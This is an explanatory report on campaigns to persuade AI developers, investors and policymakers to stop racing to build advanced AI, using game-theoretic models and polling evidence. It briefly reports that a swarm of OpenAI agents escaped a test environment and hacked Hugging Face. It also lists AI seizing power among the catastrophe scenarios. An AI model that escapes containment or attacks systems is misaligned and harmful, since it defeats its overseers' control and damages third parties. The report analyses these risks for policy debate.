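# Persuading developers, investors and policymakers that racing to build advanced AI is a mistake: the strategies and the evidence

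## The claim, the audiences and how a change of mind is measured

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to reach more capable artificial intelligence first, in which each competitor fears what it would lose by slowing down alone. The leaders are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some researchers and campaigners argue that the race is a mistake and that the companies and countries in it stand to lose along with everyone else. To change its course, they have to convince a fairly small number of senior researchers, executives, large investors, legislators and officials. These people are elites in the sense that their positions give them direct influence over AI development.

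Until recently, few people made this argument. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that even those who feared human extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected new rules for the industry, both citing competition with China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

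"Slowing down" can mean several things. Grace includes a general loss of speed, for example because funding fell, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to some category of system until there is strong confidence in its safety. In 2026 the usual demands are pacing, a pause and prohibition. Pacing limits how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. A pause temporarily stops some training or release. Prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

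### Four claims that people run together

The first claim is that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Trump calls the warnings of catastrophe a hoax.

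A second claim is that competition makes the danger worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons: very capable AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and racers tend towards secrecy, which makes open debate about the risks harder. People who believe in the danger can still doubt this second claim. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out the counterargument that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and work with, so slower AI might also mean slower safety research.

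The third claim is that one's own side would do better if everyone slowed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs for two competitors to show how their opponents see the situation. A competitor who races alone gets 4, each gets 3 if neither races, each gets 2 if both race, and one who holds back alone gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each competitor does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would gain by slowing together. Someone who sees the situation this way will agree that a joint slowdown would be better for both than a race, but will keep racing until someone can enforce one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves make the stronger claim that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's.

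Whether a person should race also depends on how likely they think disaster is. In a game that Grace sketches, a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose ten units in a disaster instead. At a 50% chance of disaster, the best choice is to build if the rival builds and hold back if the rival holds back. Below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and above 90%, holding back is. Grace says these numbers are made up, and they understate how bad human extinction would be compared with the expense of a research programme. The pattern still matters for persuasion. A person who thinks disaster is nearly certain needs no treaty to stay out of the race, while a person who puts the chance at 50% needs to know what the rivals will do. With these payoffs, someone who shares Amodei's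 estimate could accept the warning in full and keep building.

The fourth claim is that nobody should build AI of this kind at all. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence is wider than the usual one, because it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on the intelligence of its models as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A permanent ban would rule out this plan for reaching superintelligence more carefully.

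Anthropic accepts the earlier claims but not the later ones. In the prospectus for its stock market listing in autumn 2026, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei wants the whole industry to slow, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a sign that the company will not limit its pace on its own. People also don't have to accept the claims in order. Bernie Sanders, the senator behind the bill, also objects that AI gives a handful of companies far too much power, and that objection would stand even if the chance of extinction were tiny. Vice President JD Vance disputes the need for joint action, arguing that the companies already have the power to prevent bad outcomes and that anyone building Frankenstein should simply stop.

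### Developers, investors and policymakers

Developers decide what to train, how fast, and what to release. They include executives and the researchers under them, who can refuse work, organise or leave. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence.

Anthropic's prospectus shows what a developer would lose by slowing down. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, while models that anyone can download trail the closed ones by only about four months on average. If Anthropic alone held back new models for half a year, it might end up selling models no better than those others give away. It has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and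 servers, which it must pay however its business does, and cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double the total. If every developer slowed down, Anthropic would no longer risk falling behind free models, but it would still owe the money.

Investors fund AI companies and set their valuations, but they can have less influence over the companies' conduct than the sums suggest. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders collectively vote one special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on normal matters, while Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares. Google and Amazon still have influence over Anthropic as its suppliers and resellers. Withholding new money would work slowly because Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, although its computing commitments are at least three times as large.

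Investors would give up the growth they have paid for. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. On 19 November 2026 they bought $81.3 billion of shares, and the price closed that day 17% above the offer, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The purchase does not show which claim the buyers rejected, since some may think the warning is overblown while others may believe it but reckon that abstaining would change nothing.

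Policymakers can bind every company in their territory at once, and only they can conclude treaties with other states. They also control export rules and government purchasing. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over military use. Those who resist a slowdown fear a national loss, and Johnson said that rushing through regulation would mean losing the race to China. An executive order already rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes. Both versions of the Sanders bill went to committee after their introduction in September. Political institutions are also slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares them to a creature that needs a full day to say hello.

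These audiences also try to influence one another. The employees addressed their petition to Washington. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that lawmakers would step in if they did not, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

### From belief to action

Grace noticed that people are often convinced intellectually without changing their behaviour. A study of persuasion therefore has to state how far a change went, which can be measured in four steps: private belief, public position, support for a rule, and action that requires sacrifice.

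Private belief is what a person thinks when there is nothing to gain or lose by saying it. Nobody can observe it directly. A survey comes closest, because it can report a median without naming anyone who answered. In one survey that Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity.

A public position is a view stated under one's own name. For example, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, has put the odds that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Companies take public positions too, but those need more careful interpretation. Securities law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong, so the passage on existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus may partly reflect legal caution. The passage could also understate the danger, and thezvi thinks the company played it down to look normal.

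Supporting a rule goes further, because the person wants it to bind everyone, including their employer. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders bill and called a ban on superintelligence a positive change, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. He was still working there, although he thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

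Costly action means giving up money, position or a competitive lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, for example, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

People can reach a higher rung without having reached the lower ones. A company may delay a model because it fears a lawsuit, and a legislator may back a bill because voters like it. The rungs also apply to each claim separately. Hubinger's estimate shows his position on extinction, but not whether he wants a ban.

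### How researchers measure a change of mind

The simplest method is to ask people the same questions before and after a talk, a briefing or a reading, and treat any change in their answers as its effect. Without a comparison group, organisers cannot separate that effect from the effects of other events in between. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An official who attended a briefing and grew more worried between June and September may have been responding to that news. Grace is careful on this point when she writes that her arguing has "coincided with people moving toward my views".

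The people who answer may also be unusual. Those who accept an invitation to a briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline (self-selection). Non-response has the same effect. Grace mentions writing to roughly a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, of whom perhaps a hundred replied. If those who didn't reply care less about the topic, the replies overstate how much the whole group cares.

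Follow-up interviews, weeks or months later, can show whether a change lasted and which argument produced it. They also increase the pressure to please, because it is awkward to tell a courteous host that the briefing made no difference. People also remember their earlier opinions badly. Success rates can mislead too if they leave out people who weren't interviewed. Suppose an organisation briefs 100 officials, 30 agree to an interview and 24 of those report a change of mind. The organisation can truthfully announce that 80% of interviewees reported a change, although they make up only 24% of the officials it briefed.

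Repeated panels ask the same people the same questions at intervals, often over years, and reveal slow drift and reversals that a single follow-up would miss. But members drop out, and the bored or hostile may drop out first. Regular questioning can also make members think harder about a subject than colleagues who aren't surveyed. Panels also don't show why opinions changed.

Randomised experiments can show whether an argument changes minds. Researchers randomly assign people to read the argument or something else, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the argument. Researchers can easily recruit thousands of members of the public, but not thousands of elites. Even if all 100 United States senators took part, 50 in each group, a conventional test on a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly would need a shift of about 28 percentage points to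 have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few arguments move opinion that far. Most experiments also measure opinion minutes after the reading, in people with nothing at stake in the answer.

Signature counts record public positions, which can differ from beliefs in either direction, even though the names are public and some signatories have careers to lose. Their meaning also depends on the text that people signed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the employees' letter of July 2026 as "not a call to stop". The letter asks the government to make sure that the option of pacing exists later and does not ask anyone to slow down now, so an engineer who wants to race today could sign it in good conscience. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so their staff risked little by signing and may even have pleased management.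 The total should also be compared with the number of people who could have signed. Anthropic alone employed about 5,300 people at the end of September, and the roughly 1,200 signatures came from several companies. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, found the letter too weak or never opened the email.

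## The case that racing harms those who race

Executives and officials who put their own company or country first may refuse to slow down for the sake of humanity. Critics of racing therefore also appeal to the racers' self-interest. They accept the racers' goals and try to show that racing is a bad way to reach them.

Most of this work concerns states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose the view that an actor, usually the United States government, should let speed dominate its decisions about AI so that it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every field of thought. They find four assumptions behind the view: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate the world), that a country's security depends on who gets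 that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all of this but claim that racing makes catastrophe more likely, that winning would bring smaller benefits than racers believe, and that racers neglect better alternatives.

### The dangers of speed

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. AI with goals of its own could seize power. A small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A country that expects to lose the race could start a war to stop the leader. Rapid disruption could weaken one institution after another until society collapses. Finally, competitive pressure could lead people to gradually hand decisions to AI until they no longer control the outcome.

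Many developers hope to prevent disaster through alignment, the technical work of making AI act as its makers intend. Alignment would deal with AI that seizes power, but it would not by itself stop a dictator or a preventive war. Those dangers call for laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take more time than a race allows.

Racing could also weaken alignment research. Much of this research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a test is of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when the result is bad. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A defender of racing could answer that AI will soon do the safety research, so months matter less than the amount of AI labour available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however,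 expect a racer to spend most of that labour on capability.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the same two philosophers wrote with Matthew Rendall, pays more attention to the danger of war. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win. A nuclear power might also be quick to fire in a crisis if it feared that a rival's AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear power. He may be right, but a government that wrongly feared a first strike could still start a war.

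### What the winner would get

Second, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough for dominance. A country might overwhelm a rival whose AI is far behind its own, but not one whose AI is just behind. A wide lead is also hard to keep, because a rival could steal the leading model. On a five-level cybersecurity scale, only the top level would stop the best-resourced states, and AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. A rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centre.

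AI that improves itself might open a wide lead before rivals could react. But faster improvement also makes its makers more likely to lose control of it, and a country that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate others.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that racing endangers the country that races. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived in a sudden jump, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But methods of control are also most likely to fail during a sudden jump, they argue, and losing control of an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the country that built it. They take no position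 on how likely a loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to war. Rivals that can spy on an American project can keep up with it, and rivals that can't have reason to attack before it succeeds. They consider three ways the United States might escape this problem and reject each. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no need to race them. The United States might hide the project, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

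Even if a superintelligence could be controlled, whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A country that raced to protect its democracy from a foreign dictatorship might then lose it to a coup.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a sudden and decisive advantage. They acknowledge that most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Companies may also have reasons to race without expecting a decisive advantage. Anthropic depends on revenue from its newest models, so moving quickly earns it money long before anyone builds superintelligence. To persuade such a company, critics have to show that the dangers outweigh ordinary profits.

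Even someone who accepts the premises may choose to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would build. To dissuade it without changing its view of the technology, someone would have to convince it that the chance of China building was below 10%.

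### How the estimate of risk changes the game

A small example shows how much the case against racing depends on the estimated risk and how much on what the rival does. Two competitors, which may be companies or countries, each value winning at 100, an equal share at 60, losing to the other at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both hold back, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe, so each can expect 95% of 60, which is 57.

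Suppose first that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one competitor races and 40% if both do. A lone racer then has a 70% chance of getting 100, for an expected payoff of 70. The competitor who held back has the same chance of getting 20, for an expected payoff of 14. If both race, each has a 60% chance of getting 60, for an expected payoff of 36. The table compares these payoffs with those under higher estimates of the risk, 50% if one races and 60% if both do.

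| Chance of catastrophe (one races / both race) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% | 57 | 70 | 14 | 36 |
| 50% / 60% | 57 | 50 | 10 | 24 |

At the lower estimate, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 70 rather than 57 if its rival holds back, and 36 rather than 14 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race and get 36 when each could have had 57 if both had held back.

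At the higher estimate, racing alone brings only 50, so a competitor who expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. But if the other races, racing is still better, by 24 to 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, though some writers call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both holding back and both racing, because in either case neither competitor gains by changing course alone.

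The game changes from one to the other when the danger to a lone racer passes 43%. A campaigner who moves both sides from the lower estimate to the higher one therefore makes a promise of restraint worth keeping if the other side keeps it. But each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Higher estimates reduce the trust required. With estimates of 60% and 70%, a 37% chance that the rival will hold back is enough. Even then, a side that is sure the other will race does better by racing, and a warning about the technology is not evidence of what the other will do.

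It also matters which danger people believe in. Proving that a race between two sides would be deadly is not enough, because each side also has to believe that it would gain little by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs described earlier and lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It changes only when they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize may be smaller than racers think, and then raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation can work.

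In all of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, racing is still the better reply to a rival who races. They take no stand on what to do if the rival is certain to race, but they add that extinction might be far worse than a rival's victory, which would make the case for racing weaker than it is in their tables. Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In 2025, they saw no race to AGI under way between states, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

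### Where trust could come from

Third, *Against racing to AGI* claims that there are better ways than racing to stop a rival from gaining dominance. Governments could agree on safety rules or agree not to build AGI for now. They could inspect one another's projects and punish violations with severe economic sanctions. They could also deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025.

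Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about deterrence. If data centres became too secure for sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and a false report about a rival's project could lead to nuclear war. Better algorithms might also make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. They are much more confident that cooperation is desirable, but they do not estimate how likely governments are to achieve it. This is a gap in their argument, because they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 partly because they consider cooperation feasible.

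Katzke and Futerman think a state needs only modest assurance that its rival will hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one-ninth, compared with two-thirds in the table's example. The threshold is lower because they assign very little value to racing, even for a state that races alone. Someone who sees more value in winning will want much better proof that the rival has stopped.

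Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to show that a country is keeping its promise may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. This trade-off between transparency and security would be severe for controls on AI in general, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to check, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which are visible from outside the country, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites or to train with much less computing power. They also consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

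### Unequal estimates and additional rivals

The example assumed that both sides make the same estimate of the risk. Suppose campaigners convince one government of the higher figures while the other keeps the lower ones. The unconvinced government will race whatever the other does. The convinced government, if it knows this, will race too, since it would rather have 24 than 10, so persuading it has not changed its behaviour.

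Persuading both may not be enough either. If each believes the higher figures but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other does, neither has the two-thirds confidence it needs to hold back, so both race. They need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Public statements are one possible way to create it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading state and a lagging one that can each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find that both have reason to pause when the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the value of winning. When the harm is smaller, the leader may still pause because it fears disaster and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard uses the pause to catch up. Both are most tempted to cut corners when they are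 nearly level. Pausing becomes more attractive when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The modellers chose the 15% figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its authors include Dung and two members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

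Trust is harder to maintain with more competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each have at least four rivals. Suppose one racer is enough to undo the benefit of restraint for everyone, and each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all four do so is about 66%, just below the two-thirds that the higher estimate requires, so a company could trust each of its rivals and still decide to race.

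### What rivals know about one another

Inspections and common knowledge both depend on information, but some kinds of information make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between zero and one. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's level of precautions, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

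Every team minds losing to the others to the same degree, called enmity. If enmity is zero, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and if it is one, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best, given what the others choose.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster in a race between two teams with the highest enmity and a maximum skill of two, so that skill matters more than corner-cutting. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33%. If each also knows the other's, it is 42%.

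In this model, teams are always safest when none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that can see a strong rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing about skill cannot tell whether cutting precautions would make any difference. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the circumstances. If enmity and the maximum skill are both 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own skill and 67% when they know everyone's.

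Adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster. In the first case, in which nobody knew anything, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend mergers, joint projects and other measures that reduce enmity.

Every team in this model has to build, so the model shows how recklessly teams will race once they have started, but not whether they should race at all. It also leaves out knowledge of whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped training give the other side a reason to hold back, but they may give it a reason to hurry if they also reveal that the rival is only a month behind.

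### RAND's model of the race

The critics' conclusions depend partly on the payoffs they choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves the payoffs open. It was written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, as a neutral tool for policymakers. Its funding included gifts from philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy and Longview, which RAND says have no influence over findings.

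In a model of the race, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first country receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of disaster.

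A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the loss from a disaster, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the loss from a disaster rises above 20. Against a rival who accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because it suffers that loss either way.

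Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If a country would gain by accelerating in a single round, restraint can last only if going slowly brings higher ordinary returns. In the example with a cost of 10, a country's ordinary returns while both go slowly must exceed those from racing alone by about 1.1 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and by 10 if the chance is 50%. A campaigner who convinces governments that AGI is very near, but not that it is very dangerous, could therefore make restraint harder.

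Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries create ways to coordinate that are based on common knowledge of the global risks. This holds in both games, because acceleration is the only stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, and countries in the assurance game accelerate whenever they expect their rivals to. But RAND did not measure A, B, x or c, so despite the report's title, the model cannot show which game the United States and China are playing.

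Critics of racing can accept this mathematics. They disagree with RAND mainly about whether the prize (A) and the danger (c) rise together. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, which they list as a simplification. In their model, a country can therefore face a huge prize and a modest danger, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden jump that would make the prize huge would also make the danger huge, so anyone who raises A must also raise c. Evidence that AI can bring decisive military power while staying under control would count heavily against their argument.

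The benefit of speed also depends on whether the leader can protect its models. If a slower country can steal them, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, x is close to one half and a country gains almost nothing by accelerating. Even a small shared danger would then turn the race into an assurance game. If the leader can protect its models, the earlier incentive to race returns.

They also disagree about how much assurance governments would need. RAND's model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the risks alike, yet Abraham and colleagues still expect mistrust to persist unless each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think that two governments that recognised each other as rational might need little inspection, and that the prospect of war could be enough enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are closer to RAND. They want verification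 backed by very strong penalties, because even a small breach might decide who wins.

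## The case for staying in the race

Much of the case against racing depends on the idea that a rival might agree to hold back. Most defenders of the race don't expect any rival to agree, and some doubt that there is much danger to avoid. Within days of Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, Trump, Johnson and Vance had all rejected it, for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

### A worse winner

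Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warns that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world (Townhall, *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction*, 2026). The editors of the conservative magazine National Review wrote that slowing down would let China pull ahead, a risk "we cannot afford" (quoted in The Week).

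The argument depends on China taking the lead if the United States slows down, and on a Chinese lead being worse than the dangers of speed. To support the second premise, a columnist in Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* contrasts the 238 years that the American constitutional system has lasted with China's changes of government over the same period. The fear is that a one-party state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent at home and impose it abroad. People who think this outcome would be nearly as bad as extinction will accept considerable risk to prevent it.

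The best reply is to accept the second premise and dispute the first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts with the research institute Epoch's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. It adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while. American laboratories also have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Because each further step in capability takes several times more computing than the last, giving up some of that power would shrink the lead less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

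A lead of seven to nine months over China supports pacing more than prohibition, because a complete stop of several years would erase the lead unless China stopped too.

The United States can also protect its lead by slowing China down. In November, the Commerce Department announced licensing rules meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

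People could agree on the facts about how long the lead would last and still disagree about how much danger a country should accept to keep it, because that is largely a question of values.

### Restraint that changes only who leads

Even someone who doesn't mind which country wins might think that one country slowing down on its own achieves nothing. *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, a Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial in the Pahrump Valley Times, said that stopping American innovation "won't hinder China's ambitions". The same reasoning applies to companies. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, doubted that developers would join any new institution that made them share data and give up competitive advantages.

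Anthropic largely agrees. In June it raised the idea of a slowdown, but only if its peers agreed and there was some way to enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Defenders of the race conclude that nobody should start a slowdown, but Amodei concludes that governments must coordinate one.

Johnson's own position is harder to reconcile with this argument. He opposes a moratorium but said of the laboratories, "If they want to slow it down, they should", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). If every leading American developer took his advice, China would gain as much time as it would from a law. Johnson could answer that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown within days, whereas Congress takes months to repeal a law. He might also expect some companies to ignore the advice, but then his plan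 depends on at least one American company continuing to race.

The main reply is that followers slow down when the leader does. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. They also learn from American companies which methods work, and they buy training material more cheaply a few months after it first appears. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. If American companies spent an extra six months testing each new model before releasing it, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

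Anthropic claims that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways round them. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind, but its speed will also depend less on what American companies do, which weakens this reply. The reply also does little to reassure an American company that slows down alone, because its domestic rivals have similar resources and can overtake it without copying it.

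Most of this dispute is about facts: how much China relies on American models, whether it would reciprocate, and whether anyone could verify that it had. The Hindustan Times columnist sees little evidence so far that Beijing wants to manage AI jointly. But Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, objected on moral grounds when other companies offered to be responsible only if their rivals were. He said responsibility should be unconditional, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's.

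### The cost of waiting

Digi24 also reports that Trump expects AI to be the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. Altman supports a slower pace but wants light regulation. In October he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

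The argument is strongest when the benefit is lives saved. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. If advanced AI would prevent one death in ten from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold would rise to 0.75 points.

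Someone who puts the total risk of extinction below the threshold should therefore oppose the delay, however much it reduces the risk, but at a risk of 10% they should support it if it removes even a small part of that risk. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, thinks going slower could reduce the risk to zero, though only with radical action.

Critics also doubt that faster development would bring the benefits much sooner. In The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch cites a study of software developers. After adopting AI tools, the developers created or edited 300% more files but released only 30% more software, because people still had to check the work. Medicine may differ, but new drugs also have to go through trials. Slowing frontier development would not take away the models that doctors and scientists already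 have.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about what we would lose by delaying AI and how much safer a delay would make us, but it would not settle how much future generations count or who may accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. The Los Angeles Times columnist would not let Altman decide whether to take that risk.

### Doubts about the danger

On 14 September, Trump told a conference by phone that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world." Jensen Huang, who was speaking at the conference, also considers the risks overblown. He heads Nvidia, which designs the chips that frontier developers buy.

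Omaar (2023) made a more careful case to a Senate forum on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She compared fears of "God-like AI" with the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. No black hole appeared, and halting the research would have been a mistake. But Omaar did not dismiss the risk from AI. Since experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell who was right, she proposed an institute to design tests for artificial general intelligence, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

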